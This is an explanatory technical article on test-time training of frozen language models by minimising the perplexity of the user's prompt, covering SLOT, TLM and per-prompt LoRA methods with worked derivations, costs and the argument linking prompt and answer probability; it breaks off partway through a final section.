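# Input perplexity minimisation at test time: adapting a frozen language model to an unlabelled prompt

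## What does it mean to train a model on its own prompt?

Input perplexity minimisation adapts a language model while it is in use. When a user's prompt arrives, a program trains a small add-on so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text of that prompt. The model then writes its answer with the add-on in place. The original weights don't change, and the training doesn't use a correct answer to the prompt. The program often discards the add-on after the answer is finished.

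The technique is a form of test-time training, which covers any update to a model's parameters during use. Most of the evidence on the version that trains on the prompt alone comes from three papers. *SLOT* (2025), short for Sample-specific Language Model Optimization at Test-time, trains one vector per prompt and adds it to the model's activations just before the output. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TLM, which trains a single add-on across a whole set of unlabelled test questions from a field such as medicine or finance. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (Xu, Chen and Yin, 2026) trains a new add-on for every prompt and uses a second, much smaller network to set how much each layer changes at each training step.

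### From logits to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

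Lecture slides from Stanford University describe text generation as a loop in which the model computes the probabilities of the next token from everything before it, then samples a token from them. The slides also show how to turn a task such as sentiment classification into next-token prediction. To classify "I like Jackie Chan", one gives the model a string that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checks whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability.

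The same probabilities can score text that the model did not write. One feeds the text in, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and takes minus its natural logarithm. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and rarer tokens cost more. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, as both the TLM paper and a documentation page, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, define it:

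$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here is the calculation for a four-token prompt. The probabilities are invented, and each word is one token. A start-of-text marker precedes the prompt so that the model has a token from which to predict the first word.

| Token | Tokens before it | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start marker) | 0.10 | 2.30 |
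| like | I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Jackie | I like | 0.0025 | 5.99 |
| Chan | I like Jackie | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four NLLs add up to 11.98, the average is 3.00, and the perplexity is 20. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had picked evenly among 20 tokens at every position. Half of the total comes from "Jackie". If training raised that one probability to 0.04 and left the rest alone, the average NLL would fall to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10. (A real update shifts all four probabilities at once, and some may go down.)

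Conventions for counting predictions differ slightly. The loss in *SLOT* covers only $n-1$ predictions for a prompt of $n$ tokens, because nothing precedes the first token. With this convention, the example has three terms and a perplexity of about 25. Comparing perplexities across papers is therefore risky unless predictions are counted and text is split into tokens in the same way. For a single prompt, the choice between minimising NLL and perplexity matters less, since whatever lowers one lowers the other.

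### Targets without labels

Training a network requires targets, which people have to supply for most tasks, but a program can read them directly from a prompt because each token is the target for the tokens before it. In a prompt that begins "I like Jackie", "like" is the target for "I", and "Jackie" is the target for "I like". Pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model acquires most of its abilities, uses the same objective on a vastly larger body of text. Xu and colleagues point out that the loss, though written as the log probability of the whole prompt, is a collection of separate next-token predictions, each conditional on its context. They think it reasonable to expect some of the improvement on those predictions to carry over to the tokens of the answer.

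The amount of text a prompt provides for training varies greatly by task. For XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, the prompts contain a short instruction, the full article and the cue "Summary:". For NQ-Open, a set of questions from real users, the prompts contain only a brief instruction and the question. Many of the other prompts open with the same stock sentence about an instruction that describes a task, and close with a "Response" heading. The loss gives each token of this boilerplate the same weight as a token of the one number or name on which the answer depends.

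An unlabelled prompt does not contain the correct answer. Training on the sentiment prompt can make "Chan" more probable after "Jackie", but the word "positive" is never a target. The model is also trained to predict any misspellings or false premises in the prompt, just like the rest of the text. In the TLM paper, Hu and colleagues want to minimise the perplexity of the answer $y$ given the input $x$, but only $x$ is available at test time. They therefore minimise the perplexity of $x$ and hypothesise that the perplexity of $y$ will fall with it. The case for input perplexity minimisation depends on how often this hypothesis holds. In *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) object that minimising input perplexity is not directly aligned with the reasoning that a particular question needs. Their own method has the model generate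 similar problems with solutions, and trains it on those.

### Frozen models, adapters, LoRA and steering vectors

A frozen model is one whose original weights do not change. Training still runs the prompt through those weights to compute the loss, but it adjusts only added parameters. A set of added parameters that is small compared with the model is called an adapter. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for training them, uses the term in a similarly broad sense, in which the pre-trained parameters $\Theta$ stay fixed and training searches for the small set $\Phi$ that gives the lowest loss. The earlier *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) used the term more narrowly, for extra layers inside the network that were initialised to change almost nothing.

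TLM and the 2026 layer-wise study both use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for ordinary fine-tuning. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists largely of big weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is $d_{\text{out}}\times d_{\text{in}}$, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}}\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small. The adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters, compared with $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ in the original matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. With these sizes, a square matrix has 16,777,216 parameters and its adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, so the program trains about 0.4% as many parameters.

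TLM uses rank 8 and the layer-wise study uses rank 4. Both attach LoRA only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers, where information from earlier tokens reaches each position. At the start $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, subtracting $BA$ from the adapted weights restores $W$. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move.

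A steering vector acts on the activations and leaves every weight matrix alone. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the operation as

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. Researchers commonly derive $v$ from examples of a behaviour they want to increase or suppress. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the attractions: the approach usually needs less data than fine-tuning, changes no parameters of the model and costs little to apply.

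One can also find the vector by training. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, a close forerunner of SLOT, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small GPT-2 model and trained a separate vector for each sentence to maximise that sentence's log probability. They then checked whether the model would reproduce the sentence when given the vector and a start marker. It did so perfectly when they added the vector at every position in the sixth of the model's twelve layers, scoring 100 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap. The score was only 6.72 when they added the vector just before the output matrix.

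SLOT puts its vector in that second place. In a model of width 4,096, the vector has 4,096 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the LoRA adapter for one matrix in the example above. A fixed vector at that point adds the same amount to a token's logit at every position, so it can make "Jackie" more probable everywhere but not only after "I like". The 2022 result suggests that such a vector is poorly suited to memorising a prompt word for word, though that may not matter when the aim is to answer the prompt.

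### Prompting, fine-tuning and training on the prompt

If the model gets the sentiment question wrong, the user could rewrite the prompt, for instance by putting fifty correctly labelled sentences above the question. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of adaptation that changes the model's behaviour through its input, without updating any parameters.

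A developer could instead collect labelled sentences and fine-tune on them ahead of time. In Hu and colleagues' objective for LoRA, each training example pairs a context with a target, and the loss sums the NLL of only the target tokens, given the context. What the adapter learns then applies to every later input of that kind.

Input perplexity minimisation updates an adapter on the prompt as it stands. Its loss covers the tokens of the context, whereas the fine-tuning loss covers only the tokens of the answer. The method needs no dataset of solved cases, but it does need access to the model's internals and some extra computation before the model begins its answer.

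Training on the prompt can overlap with training on labelled examples. If a prompt contains fifty solved examples, their labels are among its tokens, so training on the prompt also trains the model on those labels. "Unlabelled" then means only that the prompt doesn't include the answer to the final question.

### Adapt-and-reset, online and offline

Published results on input perplexity minimisation come from three different protocols, and the differences are large enough to change what a reported gain means.

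In adapt-and-reset, every prompt gets a new adapter. The program takes a few training steps on the prompt, generates the answer and discards the adapter, so nothing passes from one user's question to the next. SLOT works this way, and so does the layer-wise study. Xu and colleagues argue that this fits real use, where successive prompts have little to do with each other. (Their adapter trains without answers, but the network that sets its step sizes does not: they trained it beforehand on roughly 30,000 examples with reference answers for each pairing of dataset and model.)

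Online adaptation keeps the adapter from one input to the next, and the model answers each input after training only on earlier ones. Early inputs therefore get little benefit, and the order of the inputs can affect the result.

Offline adaptation trains on all the unlabelled test inputs before generating the answers that are scored. TLM's main results use this approach, with 5,000 questions per dataset. When the model answers the first medical question, it has already trained on the text of the last one, though not on any answers. Song and colleagues therefore describe TLM as a method for adapting to a domain, not to an individual query.

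A separate TLM experiment adapted the model online, with one update per hundred questions, and the scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct differed considerably between the online and offline protocols. The scores are ROUGE-Lsum, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On medical questions, the unadapted model scored 0.127, the offline version 0.237 and the online version 0.134. On agriculture questions, the online version scored higher than the offline one, at 0.158 compared with 0.132, and the unadapted model scored 0.083. The online runs also made far fewer training updates, so the two protocols differed in more than the timing of the answers.

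When the adapter is trained offline, its gain can come from vocabulary and phrasing that recur across thousands of questions in one field. Under adapt-and-reset, any gain at test time has to come from a single prompt.

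## How does the update work, step by step?

SLOT makes its change after the last layer of the network, so its update is the simplest of the three to follow. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a model of width $d$, the procedure in *SLOT* runs as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the frozen model and store the final hidden state at every position. Together these form an $n\times d$ matrix $H$.
2. Create a vector $\delta$ of $d$ zeros.
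3. Add $\delta$ to every row of $H$, multiply by the output matrix $W$ to get logits, and compute the NLL of the prompt.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$, and let AdamW, a standard optimiser, adjust $\delta$. Return to step 3 until $\delta$ has had three updates.
5. Generate the answer. For each new token, add the finished $\delta$ to the final hidden state before multiplying by $W$.
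6. Discard $\delta$.

Nothing below the output matrix depends on $\delta$, so $H$ stays the same and the program can train $\delta$ without running the network again. The paper's pseudocode recomputes $H$ in every pass through the loop, but its text and code listing store it. Training stops before the answer begins, so every answer token gets the same $\delta$.

Each prompt in a batch should have its own vector, but the published listing creates only one, of shape $1\times1\times d$, which every prompt in the batch would share. The listing therefore behaves as the paper describes only with a batch size of one.

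### What the gradient does to the predictions

Software computes the gradient in step 4 automatically, but deriving it by hand shows which tokens the update favours. The derivation is elementary calculus and not a result from the paper. Let $z_i=W(h_i+\delta)$ be the logits at position $i$, and let $q_i$ be the probabilities that the softmax makes from them. If the next token is $y$, the loss at that position is

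$$\ell_i=-\log q_{i,y}=-z_{i,y}+\log\sum_v e^{z_{i,v}}$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $q_{i,v}-1$ if $v$ is the token that occurred, and $q_{i,v}$ otherwise. The vector $\delta$ enters the logits through the same matrix $W$ at every position. Averaging over the $n-1$ predictions therefore gives

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}=W^\top(p-f)$$

where $p$ is the average of the model's predicted distributions over the prompt, and $f$ holds the frequency of each token among the tokens it had to predict. If a token makes up 6% of the prompt but received 3% of the probability on average, the model under-predicted it.

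A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ moves $\delta$ against the gradient, to $\eta W^\top(f-p)$. Here is one such step for a vocabulary of three tokens, where $W$ is the identity matrix and $\eta=1$. The last two rows apply to a position where the model's prediction equals the average $p$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction $p$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Frequency in the prompt $f$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
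| Gradient $p-f$ | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| $\delta$ after one step | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Probability after | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.205 |

The odds of token 2 against token 1 rise by a factor of $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$, and token 2 becomes the most probable. Token 3's probability rises slightly even though its logit did not change, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If the model made this prediction at every position, the prompt's perplexity would fall from 3.26 to 2.82.

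In a real model $W$ is not the identity, so the logits shift by $\eta WW^\top(f-p)$. A token's logit also rises if its row in $W$ resembles the rows of under-predicted tokens, even if the token never occurs in the prompt. Individual under-predicted tokens can fall and over-predicted ones can rise, but under-predicted tokens still gain on over-predicted ones overall, in the sense that the sum of $(f_v-p_v)$ times each token's logit change is positive.

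The gradient depends only on averages over the prompt, which limits what adjusting $\delta$ can correct. Suppose a prompt requires two predictions, first A and then B, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 both times. Then $p$ equals $f$, the gradient is zero, and $\delta$ stays at zero although the perplexity is 2. The gradient is also zero if the model gives 0.9 to the wrong token both times, first to B and then to A. More steps would not help, because the loss is convex in $\delta$ and a zero gradient means it is at its minimum.

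### How AdamW changes the first step

SLOT uses AdamW instead of the plain step above. AdamW keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step it has only one gradient $g$ to average, so coordinate $j$ of $\delta$ changes by

$$\Delta\delta_j=-\eta\,\frac{g_j}{|g_j|+\epsilon}$$

SLOT sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$. Any coordinate whose gradient is much larger than that in magnitude moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate $\eta$. With a rate of 1, the three-token example would give $\delta=(-1,1,0)$ and multiply the odds by about 7.4. At SLOT's rate of 0.01, $\delta$ is $(-0.01,0.01,0)$ and the odds rise by 2%.

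After three steps, no coordinate of $\delta$ can be much more than 0.03 from zero. But a real model has thousands of coordinates, and together they can shift a token's logit noticeably. SLOT also applies weight decay, which pulls $\delta$ towards zero, but at $10^{-8}$ it has practically no effect over three steps.

The paper's equation sums the loss over the prompt's tokens, but the code takes the mean. Under plain gradient descent, the sum would give a 1,000-token prompt a step about a thousand times larger than the mean would. AdamW divides out the overall size of the gradient, so the inconsistency is mostly harmless.

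### A new LoRA for each prompt

Xu and colleagues make their change inside the network, through rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of every transformer layer. For each new prompt, the program resets every $B$ to zero and draws every $A$ afresh, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. It then runs the prompt through the whole network, computes the NLL and sends the gradient back through the layers to update the adapter:

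$$\Phi^{(k+1)}=\Phi^{(k)}-\eta\,\nabla_\Phi\left(-\log P(x;\Phi^{(k)})\right)$$

$\Phi$ stands for all the $A$ and $B$ matrices together. After at most five of these steps, the model generates its answer and the program discards the adapter.

The first step depends on that random draw. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one of the adapted weight matrices. By the chain rule, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, leaving out a constant factor. Since $B$ starts at zero, $A$ does not move at all in the first step. The weights change by

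$$BA=-\eta\,GA^\top A$$

which is the ordinary gradient step projected onto four random directions. Two draws of $A$ therefore give two different updates for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues found that the appropriate size of the update can indeed depend on how the LoRA was initialised.

They use learning rates that would be extreme in ordinary fine-tuning. Their fixed-rate baseline uses 0.05, compared with a conventional rate of around 0.00001. As they explain, a handful of steps at the conventional rate would leave the model practically unchanged. (The second network in their own method scales a base rate of 0.01.)

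The small initial values of $A$ are probably another reason. LoRA software usually multiplies $BA$ by a constant $\alpha/r$, which is $16/4=4$ with the paper's settings. If the paper's code does this too, the first step moves the weights at 0.64% of the stated learning rate, averaged over random draws of $A$. A rate of 0.05 then acts like a rate of about 0.0003 applied directly to the weights.

### What a change inside the network can do

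SLOT adds the same vector $W\delta$ to the logits at every position, which multiplies the odds between any given pair of tokens by the same factor at each position. The effect on the output depends on how close the model's original choice was. In the example, the factor of 1.8 put token 2 ahead when its original probability was 0.3 and token 1's was 0.5. At a position where token 1 has a probability of 0.98 and token 2 has 0.01, the same $\delta$ raises token 2 to only 0.018.

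A LoRA in the attention layers can respond to context. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the hidden state $h_i$ by the query matrix and compares the resulting query with a key vector $k_j$ from each earlier token. The better the match, the more information the layer takes from that token, in the form of its value vector. An adapter on the query matrix changes the match between positions $i$ and $j$ in proportion to

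$$(BAh_i)^\top k_j$$

which depends on both tokens. An adapter on the value matrix changes the information itself. Later layers then process the result, so the final effect on the logits can differ from one position to the next. This kind of update could make "Chan" more probable after "Jackie" without making it more probable everywhere else.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how much a constant vector can achieve at different layers. They trained one vector at a single layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems, and kept the rest of the model frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one.

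Most of this gain came from making "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the improvement. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and appending "Step" to the prompt beat the vector when the model always chose its most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector cannot act on the first position alone, so it also disturbs the later steps of the solution.

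Putting the vector one layer earlier in the Qwen model raised accuracy further. When the researchers made that vector bypass the final layer's computations, its effect shrank to about that of the last-layer vector, so the extra gain depended on the final layer's processing of it. All of these vectors were trained with rewards across a whole dataset. The results show that a constant shift can be useful, but three steps on one prompt may not find one as good.

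### TLM: one LoRA for many questions

TLM uses the same kind of adapter on a much longer schedule. Hu and colleagues initialise one rank-8 LoRA and train it on a dataset's 5,000 test questions, one question at a time. (Their main results are offline, but the published pseudocode is closer to the online version, since it computes each batch's predictions before the update.)

TLM uses the Adam optimiser, a close relative of AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.00005 for specialist fields and general instructions and 0.000001 for reasoning. The higher rate is a thousandth of the one in Xu and colleagues' baseline, but TLM takes nearly a thousand times as many steps. The baseline uses a different optimiser, so the rates are not directly comparable.

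Not every question counts equally. TLM multiplies the perplexity $\mathcal{P}(x)$ of each question by a weight:

$$S(x)=\lambda\cdot\frac{\mathcal{P}(x)}{\mathcal{P}_0}\ \text{ if }\ \mathcal{P}(x)>\mathcal{P}_0,\qquad S(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

This is a simplified form of the paper's formula, with $\lambda=0.10$ and a threshold $\mathcal{P}_0=e^3\approx20.1$. A question with a perplexity of 40 gets a weight of about 0.2, and one with a perplexity of 200 gets about 1. Questions at or below the threshold get a weight of zero, and the program skips the backward pass for them.

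TLM favours high-perplexity questions more strongly than the weight alone suggests, because it minimises perplexity itself rather than its logarithm. The gradient of perplexity is $\mathcal{P}(x)$ times the gradient of the average NLL. With the weight held constant, the NLL gradient is therefore multiplied by $0.1\,\mathcal{P}(x)^2/\mathcal{P}_0$, so doubling a question's perplexity quadruples this factor. Adam dampens the effect because it normalises each step by the size of recent gradients.

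Hu and colleagues based the rule on an experiment in which they sorted questions by perplexity, trained on different portions and tested on the full set. Training on high-perplexity questions helped more, and training on those with very low perplexity sometimes hurt performance. They argue that the model already predicts the low-perplexity questions well, so training on them adds little new information and encourages overfitting.

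Hu and colleagues chose the threshold by trying $e^2$, $e^3$, $e^4$, $e^5$ and $e^6$ on the four specialist datasets that they also used to report results. The value $e^3$ was best on three of them and close to best on the fourth.

Whether a prompt passes a perplexity threshold can depend on how one counts predictions. The earlier example "I like Jackie Chan", with a perplexity of 20.0, would narrowly miss TLM's threshold, but it would pass under SLOT's way of counting.

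In the offline runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rule saved little computation, because 4,772 of the 5,000 questions still needed a backward pass. The online version needed only 1,514. Hu and colleagues attribute the online saving to questions becoming easier as the model adapts, and so falling below the threshold. But the offline model also adapts as it goes, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

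### What each method costs

The parameter counts below are for an illustrative model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and square query and value matrices.

| | *SLOT* | Xu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues (TLM, offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 4,096 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Updates | 3 per prompt | up to 5 per prompt | at most 1 per prompt |
| Backward passes through the layers | none | up to 5 per prompt | at most 1 per prompt |
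| Lifetime of the adapter | one answer | one answer | the whole test set |

The SLOT paper includes timings for 30 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Qwen2.5-7B on one V100 graphics card:

| Update steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (seconds) | 161.49 | 158.72 | 173.93 | 167.07 | 176.03 | 174.32 |

Five steps added 12.83 seconds, or 7.9%, which is about 0.4 seconds per question. The measurements are noisy, since one step took less time than none and three took less than two. The totals include the time spent generating answers, so they would change if SLOT changed the length of the answers.

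A second set of timings in the paper, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths, is even noisier. With one update step, the model generated 737 tokens per second at a learning rate of 0.01 and 868 at 0.2, although the learning rate doesn't affect the amount of work per token. The unadapted model generated 968 tokens per second. Adding one vector per token should not slow generation by a quarter, so much of this gap probably comes from the test set-up.

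A rough estimate supports the claim that SLOT adds little computation, at least when answers are long. In a model with 8 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the output matrix holds 524 million weights, or less than 7% of the total. Each SLOT step goes forward and backward through this matrix only, so three steps take about 40% as much computation as one ordinary pass over the prompt. That hardly matters if the answer runs to hundreds of tokens, though it matters more for a long document with a one-line answer. The program also has to store a score for every vocabulary token at every position of the prompt.

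LoRA takes more compute and memory because its trainable parts sit throughout the network. A diagram in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, shows the gradient passing back through every frozen layer to reach the adapters in each block. Freezing the weights avoids computing their gradients, but the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers. The program must also keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, which takes more memory as the prompt gets longer.

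With frozen weights, a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass. The model also has to process the prompt again after the last update, because the adapter has changed the hidden states. Five steps of per-prompt LoRA therefore add about ten passes over the prompt. SLOT avoids the final pass because everything computed below the output matrix is still valid.

TLM needs roughly two extra passes per question, one forward and one backward. It can also run with compressed weights. Hu and colleagues trained the adapter on a 4-bit version of Llama3-8B-Instruct.

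### Serving a different adapter to each user

Servers usually batch prompts from many users so that they read the model's weights from memory only once per batch. Xu and colleagues mention that merging a trained LoRA into the weights leaves almost no overhead during generation. Merging suits TLM, where thousands of questions share an adapter. If every user had a different adapter, merging would require a separate copy of the adapted matrices for each user.

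The server can instead keep the adapters separate. It computes $Wx$ for the whole batch with the shared weights, then adds $B_uA_ux$ for each user $u$. In the illustrative model, a rank-4 adapter takes about 4 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 8 kilobytes for a SLOT vector. Both are small enough to store, but the server has to match each row of the batch to the right adapter and keep that adapter until the user's answer is complete.

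Training is the harder part to fit in because it must finish before the first word of the answer can appear. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that limits on memory or computation may prevent deployed models from running backward passes, and they list adaptation with only forward passes as future work.

In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) replace training at test time with a separate network of about 300 million parameters that takes the prompt as input and outputs a LoRA in a single forward pass. This requires no backward pass, optimiser state or repeated updates, but the server has to keep the extra network in memory, and they first had to train it on about 1.3 million examples with answers.

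## Why should predicting the prompt better improve the answer?

Training on a prompt makes the prompt more probable, but the user wants a better answer. The TLM paper by Hu and colleagues contains the main argument that the first leads to the second. It has three premises:

1. The model predicts each answer token from the prompt and the answer tokens before it, so the way it processes the prompt affects the answer.
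2. The same parameters determine the probability of the prompt and the probability of the answer given the prompt. An update that changes one will usually change the other.
3. When a question and its answer are closely related in meaning, a change that makes the question more probable also makes the answer more probable, or at least no less so.

The first two are true of any ordinary language model, but they don't determine whether the answer's probability rises or falls. That depends on the third, which Hu and colleagues express as a condition on two gradients.

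### The cross-gradient term

Let $\theta$ be the parameters that the method trains, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the reference answer. Define

$$g_x=\nabla_\theta\log P(x),\qquad g_y=\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x)$$

Each gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log probability rises as that parameter increases. A plain training step of size $\eta$ on the prompt moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta+\eta g_x$. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the answer's log probability by multiplying its gradient by the change in the parameters:

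$$\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)=\log P_\theta(y\mid x)+\eta\,g_x^\top g_y+O(\eta^2)$$

The inner product $g_x^\top g_y$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A small enough step on the prompt makes the answer more probable if the inner product is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The three-token example of SLOT's update shows both cases. The gradient of the prompt's average log probability was $(-0.3,\,0.3,\,0)$. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at that position. If the answer is token 2, then $g_y=(-0.5,\,0.7,\,-0.2)$ and the inner product is $0.15+0.21=0.36$. The table gives the probability of each possible answer before and after a step of size 1 or 4.

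| Answer | Inner product | Before | Step of size 1 | Step of size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −0.24 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.112 |
| Token 2 | 0.36 | 0.300 | 0.415 | 0.740 |
| Token 3 | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.149 |

Token 3 has a positive inner product, and the smaller step raises its probability slightly, but the larger step in the same direction lowers it. The terms the expansion omits grow at least with the square of the step size, so they eventually outweigh the term that Hu and colleagues rely on. This matters most for adapt-and-reset, which has to make a noticeable change in a few steps.

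The derivation also assumes a plain gradient step. TLM and SLOT use Adam and AdamW, whose first step moves nearly every parameter by about the same amount. For two parameters with $g_x=(3,\,0.1)$ and $g_y=(1,\,-2)$, the inner product is 2.8, so a small plain step would help. Adam's first step would move both parameters up by about the same small amount, which would hurt because $1-2$ is negative.

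### What Hu and colleagues checked

Hu and colleagues tested the condition on Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the inner product for 400 batches of 50 question–answer pairs from their geography, agriculture, medicine and finance datasets. It was non-negative in 395 of the 400 batches (98.75%) and averaged +5.60.

This result is for batches, so it doesn't establish that the condition holds for a single prompt. The paper doesn't specify how the 50 pairs in a batch were combined. One possibility is that an inner product was computed for each pair and then averaged. If 30 pairs had an inner product of +10 and 20 had −1, the batch would average +5.60, even though a small step on the prompt would make the answer less probable for 40% of the questions.

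The other possibility is to average the question gradients and the answer gradients separately, then multiply:

$$\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_i g_{x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\!\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_j g_{y_j}\right)=\frac{1}{2500}\sum_{i,j}g_{x_i}^\top g_{y_j}$$

Only 50 of these 2,500 terms pair a question with its own answer. The other 2,450 measure whether training on one question helps with the answer to another, and they could be positive just because the texts share vocabulary and phrasing. This would be a sensible test for offline TLM, where thousands of questions share an adapter, but a weak one for adapt-and-reset.

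The size of the average is also hard to interpret. Taken at face value, an average of +5.60 means that one plain gradient step at TLM's learning rate of 0.00005 would raise the answer's log probability by 0.00028, which is a 0.03% increase in its probability. A useful gain would take many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

Hu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the questions and of the reference answers after different amounts of training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the two followed the same trend in all four fields. However, they plotted normalised values, which don't show how far the answer perplexity fell. The trends also describe whole datasets, so they don't show how often the perplexities of an individual question and its answer move in opposite directions.

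### When a more probable prompt makes the answer less probable

Xu and colleagues point out that training on a prompt can backfire even when it works exactly as intended. The probability of an answer given the prompt is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)}$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of the prompt followed by the answer. Training on the prompt raises the denominator. The answer becomes more probable only if the numerator rises by a larger factor. Here is a case with invented numbers in which it does not:

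| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(x)$ | $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-38}$ | 100 |
| $P(x,y)$ | $10^{-45}$ | $10^{-43.5}$ | 32 |
| $P(y\mid x)$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5.5}$ | 0.32 |

The prompt and answer together are 32 times as probable as before, but the answer given the prompt is less than a third as probable. Even if training had left $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged, $P(x,y)$ would have risen by a factor of 100, so a rise in $P(x,y)$ is no evidence that training helped.

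For small steps, this condition is equivalent to the one in the TLM paper. The gradient of $\log P(x,y)$ is $g_x+g_y$, so a step on the prompt raises $\log P(x,y)$ by about $\eta(g_x^\top g_x+g_x^\top g_y)$ and $\log P(x)$ by about $\eta\,g_x^\top g_x$. The difference is $\eta\,g_x^\top g_y$. Xu and colleagues' version also holds for large steps, but checking either version at test time requires the reference answer.

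They answer their own objection by saying that the loss is a sum of next-token predictions, and that what the model learns from these may transfer to the answer. This is plausible for reading comprehension, where the answer is often a phrase copied from the passage. It is less obvious for an example from TLM's medical data, in which a patient describes hostility towards family members, trouble moving and slurred speech. The reference answer suggests delirium, a word that isn't in the prompt. Training on the patient's words makes the model more likely to produce that kind of complaint, but the answer is a diagnosis in a doctor's voice.

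Xu and colleagues train their second network to set the step sizes, rather than relying on transfer alone. They consider it difficult to write a rule that enforces the condition without reference answers. The inner product is a sum over layers, so the network can change the total by scaling each layer's contribution. If one layer contributes +2 and another −3, the total is −1. Cutting the second layer's step size to a tenth changes the total to $2-0.3=+1.7$. The network can shrink a layer's update almost to zero, but it cannot reverse it.

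The table shows how much this matters in their results on two large models. It gives the average NLL per token of the reference answers, where lower is better. The test prompts came from AdaptEval, ten datasets that Hu and colleagues assembled for TLM.

| | No adaptation | One step, fixed rate | One step, learned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.2114 | 2.1907 | 1.6598 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1805 | 2.1809 | 2.1107 |

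The fixed-rate column tests the hypothesis fairly directly under adapt-and-reset. One step raised the geometric mean probability of the reference tokens by about 2% on the Llama model and left it practically unchanged on the Qwen model. With learned rates, the gains were 74% and 7%, respectively. So the prompt's gradient can be useful, at least after a network trained on reference answers has rescaled it. Some of the gain may come from what that network learned about typical answers in these datasets.

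### A more probable answer and a correct one

People who use the model care whether the answer it writes is correct, which is a further question. It helps to separate three claims:

- **The prompt becomes more probable.** Training aims at this directly, and a program can check it without knowing the answer.
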